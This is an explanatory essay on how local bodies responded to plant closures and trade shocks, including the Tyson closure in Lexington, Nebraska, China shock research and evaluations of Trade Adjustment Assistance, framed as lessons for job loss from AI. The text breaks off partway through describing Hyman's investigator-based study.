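# What local responses to plant closures and trade shocks show about handling job loss from AI

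## What local adjustment bodies are and what they are asked to do

A local adjustment body is any local or regional organisation whose task is to help workers, firms or an area recover from a large job loss, such as one caused by a factory closure or a rise in imports. It may be a state labour office that explains unemployment benefits, a local board that pays for training places, or a city council that looks for someone to take over a closed plant. National governments usually supply money and rules, while these bodies provide most of the direct help. One of the hardest tests for such bodies in the United States was the China shock, the rapid rise in imports from China from the 1990s to about 2010 and the job losses it caused. Interest in their record has revived because artificial intelligence (AI) may also create displaced workers, people who lose a steady job because the employer closes,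 moves or cuts the position. AI may displace workers faster than imports did, and in more places at once.

### A closure in Nebraska

On 21 November 2025 the meat company Tyson Foods announced that it would close its non-union beef plant in Lexington, Nebraska, a town of about 10,500 people. It emailed a letter of the same date, *Notice of Mass Layoff, Lexington, Nebraska* (2025), to two city officials and the Rapid Response Administrator at the state labour department. The attached list covered 3,212 jobs by title, including 54 skilled chuck boners, six interpreters and a chaplain. Nearly all the jobs would end around 20 January 2026.

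Americans call such a letter a WARN notice, after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. Larger employers, broadly those with 100 or more staff, must give 60 days' warning of a plant closure or mass layoff. According to the Nebraska Department of Labor, the warning must go to the workers or their union, the state labour department and the local government. Tyson gave exactly 60 days' warning, from 21 November to 20 January. The offices that receive a notice cannot forbid the closure. Five days after Tyson's letter, Fortrex (2025), the plant's cleaning contractor since 2013, sent the state its own notice and described Tyson's decision as unforeseen.

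The Nebraska Governor's Office, in *Governor Pillen Announces Joint Response to Tyson Closure*, named four state departments (labour, health and human services, economic development, agriculture) that would work with local charities. On 3 and 4 December they held a "rapid response" event at the county fairgrounds. In the US, rapid response means that a public layoff team meets workers after a layoff notice arrives, usually before their last day, and explains unemployment insurance, job search and other support. Staff travelled from across the state, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Lexington rallies again as rapid response event continues for Tyson employees* (2025). Over 1,600 people came to these events and to job fairs within two weeks, and nearly 600 registered on the state's employment website, according to the Governor's Office's *Gov. Pillen Provides Progress Update on Tyson Support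 Services*.

After the plant closed, unemployment in surrounding Dawson County rose from 3.4% in January to nearly 17% in February, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Lexington to buy some Tyson assets in bid to rebuild* (2026). On 12 March, 51 days after the closure, the US Department of Labor (2026) awarded Nebraska a National Dislocated Worker Grant of $1,671,239 for employment services and training in seven counties. These federal grants are for layoffs too large for existing resources to handle. The city began talks in April to buy some of Tyson's property. In October the council ratified the purchase of about 420 acres of farmland and the wastewater facilities (Mohler 2026, *Lexington City Council ratifies purchase of real estate from Tyson Foods*), but not the plant building.

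### Workers, employers and the town

Officials in Lexington were doing three jobs at once, and it helps to keep them apart.

The state labour department was mainly responsible for getting workers into new jobs, and the city for attracting or keeping employers. The city wanted a wastewater plant because owning one would help it attract another manufacturer. History Nebraska's *How a Lexington meatpacking plant changed Nebraska* describes an earlier slump in which twenty-six buildings in the commercial part of town stood vacant at one point. In 1988 the meatpacker IBP announced that it would buy an old factory in Lexington and employ 1,200 to 1,300 people. Tyson later bought IBP, including the plant that has now closed.

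The remaining job is to keep services and the town's finances going. Dennis and Thompson (2025), in *Economic Impacts of the Tyson Beef Plant Closure in Lexington, Nebraska*, used an input-output model, which traces how a plant's purchases and its workers' pay pass through other businesses. They estimated that the closure would eliminate 7,003 jobs across the state, including those at the plant, and reduce Dawson County's local sales tax revenue by $2.771 million a year. This type of model does not account for laid-off workers finding other jobs, so the figures describe the loss before anyone adjusts. Charity covered part of the loss through an emergency fund for bills and food, set up by the Lexington Community Foundation and an anonymous donor, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Nebraska community faces uncertainty after Tyson closure*. By November 2026 the foundation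 was moving from relief to long-term revitalisation, according to the Lexington Clipper-Herald's *Community Relief efforts evolve into long-term revitalization initiative* (2026).

These tasks can conflict. A former Tyson worker who moves to a job at a meat plant in Garden City, Kansas, is a success for the labour department, but Lexington loses a taxpayer, a customer and perhaps some schoolchildren. A new employer can restore the tax base without hiring many of the people Tyson laid off. Anyone who claims that a local body "worked" therefore needs to say at which task.

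### The main types of body

A **task force** is a temporary body that brings public agencies, unions and employers together to handle one closure. A governor, mayor or minister usually convenes it. It rarely has much money of its own, so it relies on its members' contributions and any special grant from the national government. It cannot reverse the firm's decision and often cannot direct its members' budgets. Lexington had a looser arrangement. After the closure, Governor Jim Pillen and the state labour commissioner met people from the school board, city council, hospital, community foundation and chamber of commerce, according to the Nebraska Governor's Office's *Gov. Pillen, Senators and Agency Leaders Part of Lexington Leaders Meeting*. The plant had no union, so the workers had no elected representative to send.

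The **workforce board** is permanent. Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), which funds US job centres and training, each local area has a board that directs the federal money and oversees the job centres. Local elected officials appoint the members, most of whom must be business people. Rapid-response teams operate under the same Act. The state agency that administers WIOA money provides this service, normally together with the local board. A board can pay for career advice and training, but it cannot make an employer hire or set the size of its federal grant, and it is not responsible for rescuing a town's budget.

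A **redevelopment authority** is a public body that buys, clears and prepares land and buildings for new owners. Its money comes from the city or state, from borrowing against future property taxes, and from grants, including those from the Economic Development Administration (EDA), the US federal agency that funds development in distressed areas. This work is place-based policy, meaning aid directed at an area rather than at individuals. A redevelopment authority can make a site cheap and ready, but it cannot control whether a firm comes, and it seldom helps laid-off workers directly.

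In a **joint employer-union council**, employers and unions run the help for laid-off workers themselves. Sweden's job security councils are the best-known example. Employers pay a small percentage of their wage bill into them under collective agreements, and the councils' advisers work with people who lose their jobs. Since the money arrives every year, a council does not have to raise funds after each closure. But it helps only workers covered by the agreements, and it cannot create vacancies in a town that has none.

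### Adjustment capacity

Adjustment capacity is the number of displaced workers a system can move into new work in a given period. Job fair attendance does not measure it, since people can attend and still be out of work a year later. Capacity depends on money, staff, time, information and legal authority, and a shortage of any one can limit the use of the others.

The federal grant for Lexington, Nebraska, is small next to the layoff, at about $520 for each job on Tyson's list. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for workers who lost jobs to trade, the average completed training course cost $13,062 and lasted 512 days in fiscal 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2019). At that price the whole grant would train about 128 people. The grant is also for cheaper services,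 such as job search help and on-the-job training, and workers also have unemployment insurance and the state's ordinary job centres.

Extra staff are harder to find than extra money. Nebraska could bring in people from across the state because only one large plant was closing. If ten towns had received closure notices in the same month, those people would have been busy in their own areas. This limit on staff is probably the most important difference between a single closure and a broad wave of job loss.

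How much time advisers have to help workers depends partly on the law and partly on the employer. In April 2026 Nebraska passed a law that raises the notice period to 90 days for employers with more than 100 staff, after Lexington residents helped collect nearly 1,000 signatures for it. Tyson also let its last workers go in stages, and the plant did not fully close until late July, as Mohler (2026) wrote in *Locals ask what's next for Tyson*. A staggered shutdown gives advisers fewer people to see each week.

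Officials learn from a WARN notice how many jobs will go and when, but not which workers have savings, speak little English or would be willing to move. New York requires more than federal law does. Notices there also go to school districts and local elected officials, and employers must tick a box if AI caused the layoff, as Dunn, a Harvard law student, explains on the labour-law site OnLabor. But an employer that shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled has no mass layoff to report, and AI could well cut jobs this way.

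Local bodies can act only within their legal authority. Lexington could buy the farmland because Tyson agreed to sell it. Local bodies also don't control the number of vacancies within commuting distance, which matters a great deal in a county of about 24,000 people. John McCoy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, used research on earlier mass layoffs to estimate that unemployment in Dawson County might reach 27% within three years. He explains that larger places usually have a wider mix of employers to hire people who lose their jobs.

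### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Much of the American evidence comes from TAA, which local job centres delivered under federal rules. Workers' chances of getting help depended heavily on the year they lost their jobs. Congress created TAA in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs and promised help to those hurt by foreign competition. Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and the Tariff Commission, a federal trade body, ruled on each case. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that the commission approved none of the 26 applications filed in the program's first six-plus years. The first approvals came in November 1969. In 1974 Congress loosened the test and moved decisions to the Labor Department, with a 60-day limit. Between 1975 and 1981, 1.3 million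 workers qualified. Costs jumped in 1980 as the car industry laid people off. Congress cut the allowances in 1981, and the share of applications approved fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982.

Later changes also widened and narrowed the programme. From 1988, workers had to train to receive cash (Guth and Lee, *A Brief History of the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance Program for Workers*, 2017). Congress opened the programme to service workers in 2009, then cut and restored parts of it several times. In July 2021 eligibility shrank again to people who made goods. A year later the programme lapsed, and the Labor Department could certify no new groups, although workers already in the programme kept their benefits (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*, 2022). A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*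 (2026), would revive TAA and let joint labour-management organisations apply on workers' behalf. It was still in a House committee when LegiScan (2026) last recorded its status.

A petition was the application that opened the door, and a group had to make it. Under the 2015 rules the workers, their union, their firm or the state filed a two-page form with the Labor Department. Investigators then checked whether foreign trade had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, which meant that it was an important cause though not necessarily the largest. Competing imports could satisfy the test, as could a move of production abroad or the loss of business with a firm that had already qualified. If the answer was yes, the department issued a certification. It covered everyone the firm laid off from an "impact date", up to one year before the petition, until two years after the certification. Each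 worker then applied separately at a job centre for benefits:

- training, with advice and job search help;
- weekly income support during training, for up to 130 weeks including ordinary unemployment benefit;
- for those aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job, wage insurance, which paid half the gap between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years.

Lexington's workers would probably have failed the test even if the programme had still been open, because Tyson attributed the closure to losses in its beef business, and cattle were scarce. Critics of TAA have long objected that people laid off for reasons other than trade need help just as much. Hornbeck (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy*, presents that objection alongside supporters' arguments that TAA would speed up adjustment, share the cost of freer trade and win votes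 for trade bills. Congress added a version for whole communities in 1974 and dropped it in 1982, then added one again in 2009 and dropped it in 2011 because it overlapped with other federal programmes. TAA for Firms, which the EDA ran, was far smaller than the workers' programme. It was also slow, with firms spending an average of 57 months in it after certification, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

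### How to tell whether a body made a difference

The history leaves open how much job loss local bodies can handle, which designs worked, and whether the answers would hold for job loss from AI.

None of them can be judged simply by counting successes. The Labor Department reported that 89% of TAA workers who completed training in fiscal 2015 earned a credential or a school diploma, but that figure cannot show how many of them would have found equally good work without the course. Most displaced workers eventually find work. People who sign up for training may also be more determined than those who do not, or they may have worse prospects and so less to lose by spending a year in class. An evaluator therefore needs a comparison group of people who closely resemble the participants but did not get the help. A randomised trial creates this group by assigning places by lottery. In a natural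 experiment, an accident of rules or timing determines who gets help.

The problem is worse for towns, because there are fewer of them and they differ more. If unemployment in Dawson County is back at 5% in 2028, the cause might be the labour department's work, the city's purchase of the wastewater plant, or unemployed people leaving for Kansas. In 1988 Governor Kay Orr credited the state's tax incentives with bringing IBP to Lexington, but IBP might have come without them. To find out whether help made a difference, a researcher would have to compare the town with similar towns that lost a plant and had no such help, looking at jobs and population as well as the unemployment rate.

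## What import competition did to the places it hit

A fair comparison for one town that loses its plant is hard to find. The China shock hit hundreds of local economies at once, some badly and some hardly at all, so economists could compare them with each other. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson did the best-known work, publishing their first study in 2013 and since following the same places up to 2019. They measured the size of the harm that local adjustment bodies had to deal with, how long it lasted and who bore it.

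### Measuring exposure

Customs records do not show which town's jobs a shipment of sofas replaces. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, therefore worked out the pressure on each place from what it made. They used 722 commuting zones, groups of US counties within which most people both live and work. For each industry they divided the rise in US imports from China by the size of the US market for that industry's goods at the start. They then weighted each industry by its share of the zone's jobs and added up the results:

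$$\Delta IP_i = 100 \times \sum_j \frac{L_{ij}}{L_i} \times \frac{\Delta M_j}{Y_j + M_j - X_j}$$

$L_{ij}/L_i$ is the share of zone $i$'s workers in industry $j$, and $\Delta M_j$ is the rise in that industry's imports from China. The denominator of the second fraction is the size of the US market, measured as American factories' shipments plus imports minus exports.

Alder and Birch are two invented zones, each with 100,000 workers, of whom 20,000 work in factories. In this example, furniture imports from China rise by $12 billion between 2000 and 2012, equal to 20% of a $60 billion market. Imports of processed food rise by $1.5 billion, equal to 0.5% of a $300 billion market.

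| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture workers | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Food-processing workers | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| Furniture's contribution | 0.12 × 20 = 2.40 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 |
| Food's contribution | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
| Exposure over 12 years | 2.44 | 0.49 |
| Exposure per decade | 2.03 | 0.41 |

In the real data, exposure per decade was 0.51 at the 25th percentile and 1.17 at the 75th, so Alder would count as hard hit and Birch as lightly hit. They have the same number of factory jobs and differ only in what the factories make. The regressions hold the manufacturing share constant, so they compare places like these two rather than factory towns with office cities. Exposure was also very uneven among workers. Most Americans had none, according to EIG's *AI versus the China Shock*, and AI exposure may be much less concentrated.

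US imports can rise for reasons unrelated to China. During a housing boom, Americans buy more sofas, both imported and domestic, so Alder's factories might hire even as imports rise. A simple comparison of imports and jobs would then understate the damage from import competition. To isolate the import growth that began in China, the economists used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland) to predict the growth in US imports in each industry, and kept only the predicted part. If Chinese furniture sales also grow quickly in Denmark and Japan, the cause is probably China's factories rather than American home-buyers.

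Economists call such a predictor an instrument. It works only if imports are the sole way it affects American towns. A change in technology that hurt furniture makers in every rich country would violate this condition. One warning sign would be that the most exposed zones were already doing worse before the imports arrived. The authors and other researchers checked for this and found no sign of it in the large majority of tests.

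### Jobs, income and migration up to 2019

The 2013 study estimated that import competition eliminated around 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. In exposed zones, the share of adults in work fell by almost as much as the share in factory jobs. These findings undercut the view, held by most economists until then, that the losses from trade would spread thinly. They had expected laid-off furniture workers to change industry or move, so that similar workers everywhere would share the pressure on wages.

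The shock was still going on at that point, so the damage might have been temporary. Import competition from China then levelled off. China supplied 23.4% of US manufacturing imports in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018. The 2021 paper could therefore follow the same zones for nearly a decade after the competition had stopped growing.

The affected places had not recovered by 2019. For each point of exposure per decade, the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs was 1.45 percentage points lower by 2007 and 1.79 points lower by 2019. Employment outside manufacturing did not change measurably, and the total employment rate was 1.74 points lower. Alder's exposure is 1.63 points higher than Birch's, so its employment rate was about 2.8 points lower than it would have been with Birch's exposure. In a zone with 150,000 working-age residents, that is roughly 4,200 fewer people employed, seven years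 after the import surge ended.

Household surveys show a somewhat smaller fall in total employment, 1.23 points per point of exposure. Using the midpoint of the estimates from the two data sources, Autor and colleagues concluded that 86% of the lost manufacturing employment showed up as lower total employment.

National totals are less certain than comparisons between zones, because any total requires an assumption about what happened in zones with no exposure, which the method cannot measure. The 2021 paper attributes 55% of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population to Chinese imports. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs to the China shock.

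Between 2000 and 2019, income per head also grew 1.76 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government transfers per head grew about 2.7 points more. (The paper prints 1.81 for transfers, but that figure comes from multiplying by the t-value, 2.75, instead of the coefficient, 4.03.) Even so, transfers fell far short of replacing the lost income.

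Most of the increase in transfers was in Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive after retiring or after doctors find them unable to work. Spending on programmes for poor households barely rose. Judging by the spending, government mainly supported people in these places after they had left work for good.

Few people moved away, and the working-age population as a whole did not fall by a clearly measurable amount. Some immigrants and adults aged 25 to 39 did leave, and the number of adults in that age group grew about 3.9 points less in the more exposed zone. Falling house prices may have kept others from moving, since owners could not sell for enough to buy elsewhere and the town became cheaper for renters.

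### Places recovered, but their workers did not

A zone's employment rate cannot show whether the people working there in 2019 are the same people who lost jobs in 2003. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) linked unemployment insurance records to census and tax data to follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. It measured effects per standard deviation of exposure, roughly the gap between an average zone and a clearly hard-hit one.

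| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs per working-age resident in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs per working-age resident in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs per working-age resident in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate of current residents | −1.4 | −1.0 |

In the last two rows, the number of jobs more than recovered, yet a smaller share of residents had one because the population grew faster. Suppose a zone has 100,000 working-age people and 70,000 jobs, an employment rate of 70%. If it adds 2,100 jobs while its working-age population grows by 5%, it has 72,100 jobs for 105,000 people, and the rate falls to 68.7%.

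All of the net gain in jobs came after 2010, a decade after the surge began. More than half of the gross gains were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. About 62% of the net new jobs paid wages in the bottom third of the 2000 national earnings distribution, and 6% paid wages in the top third.

Most of these jobs went to people who had been children in 2000 or to adults with no recorded US job that year, many of them immigrants. Women accounted for about three-quarters of the net increase and college graduates for more than 95% of it. Factory workers who switched to another local industry accounted for less than 6% of the growth outside manufacturing.

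For each standard deviation of a zone's exposure to import competition, people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 were about one percentage point less likely to be employed in 2010. Most of that gap had closed by 2019. Job placement counts alone might have missed the lasting harm, because fewer of these workers had reached well-paid jobs, more had moved into low-paying industries, and on average they had not made up their lost earnings. *The China shock*, an earlier review by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, likewise describes more job changes and lower lifetime income among exposed workers.

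By 2019, workers in places more exposed to import competition were 1.6 percentage points less likely to hold a job in another commuting zone than similar workers in less exposed places. Fewer people came in from other zones as well. The reasons are unsettled, but family ties, lack of savings and cheaper housing could all keep people where they are, and the places they might have moved to were often losing factories too.

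The 2021 paper estimated that exposure had a negative effect on the working-age population, though the estimate was not clearly different from zero. The 2025 paper estimated a positive effect of 3% to 5% per standard deviation of exposure. Part of the difference may come from the shorter list of control variables in the 2025 regressions, since adding a zone's earlier age structure and growth shrinks the 2025 estimate. I trust the fall in manufacturing jobs and employment rates, which both papers find, more than the exact size of the later rebound.

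### Where the damage was worst

Two areas of North Carolina faced similar import pressure but had very different resources for coping with it. Between 2000 and 2012, import penetration rose by 4.4 percentage points in North Hickory, a furniture area, and by 3.4 points in Raleigh-Cary. Both were among the most exposed 5% of zones. In 2000, 43.0% of North Hickory's working-age residents had a manufacturing job and 15.6% had a degree, compared with 17.0% and 34.2% in Raleigh-Cary.

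Autor and colleagues split all 722 zones by their share of graduates. In zones with few graduates, each point of exposure had cut the total employment rate by 2.47 points by 2019, of which manufacturing accounted for 1.74 points. Local employers outside manufacturing therefore cut jobs too, and the working-age population did not shrink. In zones with many graduates, exposure eventually raised the employment rate, and its effect on income per head had faded almost to zero by 2016.

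Much of that better record came from people leaving. In the well-educated zones, each point of exposure reduced the working-age population by about 9%, and the authors attribute more of the rise in the employment rate to these departures than to new jobs. A local body there could report a falling jobless rate without having placed anyone in a job.

Dependence on a few industries also seems to have made the effects worse. The losses were concentrated in 619 mostly smaller, more specialised zones, while the 103 larger zones with more varied industries lost little employment overall. The paper calls this conclusion tentative, because for most outcomes and years it could not rule out that the two groups fared the same.

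Workers who started with low pay lost the most. Employment fell sharply among manufacturing workers from the bottom third of earnings, mainly because fewer of them moved up into well-paid jobs. Those in the middle third also lost work, and more of them dropped into the bottom third. Some of the middle group stayed in manufacturing and in their home zone but still missed the pay rises they would otherwise have had. Workers from the top third lost jobs in the first decade but had nearly caught up by 2019. Black workers held only 9% of manufacturing jobs in 2000, yet among workers without degrees, net employment losses were nearly as large for Black workers as for white workers.

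### The decline of coal

The same pattern had appeared earlier in coal country. US coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000. In the 2021 paper, the economists studied this decline with a similar method, weighting the national fall in coal jobs by coal's share of each zone's employment in 1980.

Employment rates in coal zones kept falling relative to other zones until 2003. They were still clearly lower in 2006, 26 years after the decline began. Later estimates are also negative but too imprecise to be sure of. Pay per worker was still lower in 2019. People didn't leave in noticeable numbers until about 25 years into the decline.

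Coal's decline did far less damage nationally than the China shock, because only 258 zones had any coal jobs. It lowered the employment rate by an average of about 0.04 percentage points, compared with 1.55 for the China shock.

Zones recovered more fully from the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 than from import competition. Those hit harder by the recession lost jobs quickly, but by 2016 more than two-thirds of the gap in employment rates had closed, and their populations were growing faster than elsewhere. The recovery then stalled before it was complete. Local economies seem to recover much better when customers return to the same employers than when the industry is gone. AI could cause either kind of job loss, but a task that software has taken over is unlikely to return to workers in the next upturn.

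### The dispute over the size of the harm

Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) accept that exposed places lost factory jobs but dispute how much work disappeared with them. *The China Shock Revisited* uses confidential Census Bureau records of firms and finds that exposed places shifted from manufacturing to service jobs, mostly within firms that cut production while expanding services. About 40% of the manufacturing loss came from establishments that stayed open and changed their main activity, for example to research, management or wholesale. A site that stops making furniture and starts importing it loses all its manufacturing jobs in the data, even if it keeps some of its staff.

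In an earlier version of their paper, from 2019, Bloom and co-authors reported that service jobs eventually more than replaced the jobs lost in well-educated zones but not in others. Autor, Dorn and Hanson confirmed that split in 2021, but they did not find the general rise in service jobs that Bloom's group reported for exposed zones. Their 2025 records do contain such a rise, mostly after 2010, so the two groups now disagree more about who got the jobs than about how many there were.

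If a factory became a warehouse and kept its staff, Autor and colleagues' worker records would count those people as having moved out of manufacturing. All such moves together make up only about 14% of the net decline in manufacturing employment, so few factory workers can have stayed with the same employer in a new line of business.

A different challenge comes from general-equilibrium models, which simulate the whole economy, with prices, wages and trade all adjusting to each other. Comparing zones can show that Alder did worse than Birch, but not whether cheaper goods left both better off. Models can estimate that, but they have to assume how people move between jobs and places.

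In the model of Caliendo and co-authors (2019), workers find it hard to change state or industry but do so over time, and most of this movement is over about 13 years after the shock began. The average American is 0.20% better off, and gains differ little between states. Galle and co-authors assumed that workers cannot leave their region. They found an average gain of 0.22%, with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points across commuting zones. If these figures are right, trade with China made the country slightly better off and left few places much worse off.

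Autor and colleagues replied by comparing the models' spread of gains and losses with their own. Their estimates imply a standard deviation of 1.22 points in income per head, about four times as wide as Galle's. They then added the models' average gain to every zone and counted how many still lost:

- with a gain of 0.22%, 223 zones with 32.8% of the population;
- with a gain of 0.44%, 173 zones with 15.9%;
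- with a gain of 1.25%, taken from a much higher estimate of how far Chinese imports lowered prices, 82 zones with 6.3%.

The income estimate behind these counts is only marginally significant for 2019, so the counts are rough. The reply still makes a strong case on the point that matters to local bodies, which is that the average gain can be positive while one American in sixteen, or one in three, lives in a place that lost. The 2025 findings also weaken the assumption that people gradually move to better places, since movement out of exposed zones fell.

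Some critics argue that robots or competition from other low-wage countries would have closed the same factories even without Chinese imports. Autor and colleagues answer that the zones exposed to Chinese imports were mostly not the ones exposed to automation, and that technological change did not speed up abruptly after 2001. This supports the view that imports explain when and where the losses happened, but it does not rule out that some of those factories would have closed later.

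### Harm measured with the existing help in place

None of these studies tests the effect of a local adjustment body. Exposed zones had job centres, unemployment insurance and Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) throughout the period, but the regressions include no measure of how much help each zone received, how quickly it came or who ran it. The estimates therefore show the average harm that remained after that help. If an excellent workforce board halved the losses in one zone, that would not be visible in the average.

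Lasting damage is weak evidence that local help fails, because the damage might have been worse without the help, or the help may have been too small to matter. Autor and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which they judged in 2021 to be far too small to have reached most workers who lost jobs to imports. Exposed areas also lost property tax revenue, so some local governments had less to spend as need rose.

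The 2025 results matter for designing aid because they separate two groups it might reach, laid-off workers and newcomers. A subsidy that brought a new employer to Alder in 2012 would have gone to a place where newcomers were taking most new jobs. Furniture workers laid off in 2003 would have gained only if the employer hired them, or if a busier town raised their pay or the value of their homes. They were unlikely to have moved away, so aid to the town could still reach them.

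## What Trade Adjustment Assistance did for the workers it reached

Autor and colleagues could not tell how much the existing help had achieved. Economists have tried to measure the effects of TAA since about 1980, with conflicting results. One team estimated its net cost to society at almost $54,000 per participant. Another economist found that workers from approved plants earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choice of comparison group.

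### Early comparisons with people on unemployment benefit

*Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) compared workers who received TAA in 1976 with a matched sample of people on ordinary unemployment insurance, the natural comparison because both groups had lost jobs and were drawing benefits. Mathematica, a policy research organisation, surveyed workers who had started on TAA in that same year. In results published in 1981, it concluded that TAA services "did little to mitigate" their losses, as Leibenluft recounts.

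Mathematica evaluated the programme again using workers from the late 1980s. It concluded that the programme was reaching the right people, but that training had not raised earnings by much in the three years after the first benefit claim. Other researchers reanalysed the same data, with more detail about workers' situations before the layoff, and found no gain in earnings. But people who had trained were more likely to have a job than people who had a waiver from training.

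In 2011, Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci similarly found no statistical evidence that TAA as a whole improved recipients' chances of finding a job, but they found that among recipients, training raised those chances by 10 to 12 percentage points and reduced earnings losses by 8 to 10 points.

Comparing trained with untrained recipients has its own weakness, because the two groups might have fared differently even if nobody had trained. Under the 2002 rules, a state could waive the training requirement for workers who expected their old employer to call them back, who were within two years of retirement, or whose health ruled out a course. Some untrained recipients were therefore unlikely to work again, and others expected to return to their old employer.

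### The 2012 Mathematica study

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), the most widely cited evaluation, covers the programme under the 2002 rules. The researchers considered a lottery for places the ideal test, but the law entitled every eligible worker to help, so they built a matched comparison group instead.

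The researchers sampled TAA participants in 26 randomly chosen states, which had about 90% of all eligible workers, from plants approved for the program between November 2005 and October 2006. The comparison workers had lost manufacturing jobs in the same local areas and claimed unemployment insurance over the same period, but had no access to TAA. For each worker, the researchers calculated a propensity score, the probability that a person of that age, sex, race, past pay and home area would be a TAA participant. They then interviewed comparison workers whose scores were close to those of participants.

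In the interviews, the team found differences between participants and comparison workers that were not in the official records, such as how long people had held their old jobs and whether they expected to go back. The team reweighted the comparison group to balance these differences as well. It conducted the last interviews about 51 months after the first benefit claim, with 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers.

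TAA led people to get far more training after losing their jobs, but participants earned much less than the comparison group. About 66% of participants took some kind of training, compared with 27% of the comparison group, and the average participant spent 49 weeks in training rather than 6. By the end, 51% of participants had earned a credential, compared with 21% of the comparison group.

| Year after benefit claim | Weeks worked, TAA | Weeks worked, comparison | Earnings, TAA | Earnings, comparison | Earnings gap |
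|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 25.5 | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 37.8 | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 37.1 | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 |
| All four | | | $42,939 | $80,072 | −$37,133 |

(Amounts are in 2006 dollars. The yearly rows do not add up exactly to the total, presumably because the fourth year covers fewer people.)

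The earnings gap between participants and the comparison group narrowed by about $9,700 from the second year to the fourth. Roughly two-thirds of that came from participants earning more. The rest came from falling earnings in the comparison group, whose members had gone back to work earlier and were now living through the recession.

Part of the problem was that only 37% of those who took occupational training had a job in the field they had trained for. The share was above half for truck driving and similar transport work, production jobs and skilled health care, and about a third for office support, health care support and repair work.

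Participants under 30 had the largest earnings losses at first, because they were the most likely to enroll in training. From about the middle of the third year, their earnings no longer differed measurably from the comparison group's. Participants aged 60 and over earned less than the comparison group throughout.

Schochet and colleagues also compared only workers who had used up their unemployment insurance, which was more favourable to the programme. More than 80% of all TAA participants had used it up, against about 45% of the comparison workers. If TAA caused this gap by paying people to stay in class, the main comparison is fair. But many participants may have turned to TAA only after months of failing to find work, in which case they were harder to place from the start. In the restricted comparison, TAA had raised employment by the last quarter and made no difference to earnings. The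 researchers treated this as an upper limit on the programme's effect and thought the true effect plausibly lay between the two estimates.

### Counting the cost to society

Dolfin and Schochet (2012), in *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, put a dollar value on these results. They valued participants' lost output as lost pay plus fringe benefits, then added the cost of training, tax credits, administration and other services. Income support mostly cancels out for society as a whole because taxpayers' money goes to workers. Lost output is a loss to society, and it was the main reason the program's estimated costs exceeded its benefits by so much.

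The net cost to society was $53,802 per participant. Participants bore $26,837 of it, even after counting their extra benefits and lower taxes, and everyone else bore $26,965. When the comparison included only claimants who had exhausted their unemployment benefits, the estimated cost to society fell by almost half, to $27,494, and the cost to the participant fell to $9,565.

Four years is a short time to judge a course that takes two years. Dolfin and Schochet calculated that participants would break even if they earned $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement, or $757 more under a comparison more favorable to the program. A gain of $757 a year is modest for a vocational certificate. But participants were still earning less than the comparison group at the end of the fourth year, so reaching the $2,124 figure would have required their earnings to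 rise by more than $5,000 a year relative to that group.

The evaluators listed other reasons for caution. Participants finished their courses and looked for work during a severe recession, while most of the comparison workers had jobs when it began. The two groups could also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how many jobs were left in each worker's old industry. The $53,802 leaves out any benefit from helping to make freer trade politically possible. Dolfin and Schochet thought this benefit could outweigh the whole cost even if TAA's help was modest.

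### Approval that depended on the investigator

Whether a plant's petition was approved depended partly on which official handled it. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) used that element of chance in place of a lottery.

1. Supervisors in Washington assign each petition to an investigator, mainly according to who has room in their caseload, though experience with a company or industry also plays a part.
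2. Investigators differ in how readily they approve. Hyman scored each one by the share of petitions they had approved, leaving out the petition in question so that a plant's own result could not affect the score.
3. Because some investigators specialise, the analysis compares petitions within the same narrow industry and adjusts for each investigator's experience there. What remains should be close to chance.
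4. Workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators were more likely to get TAA. Any later difference in their average earnings should come from the extra approvals, so Hyman divided one by the other.

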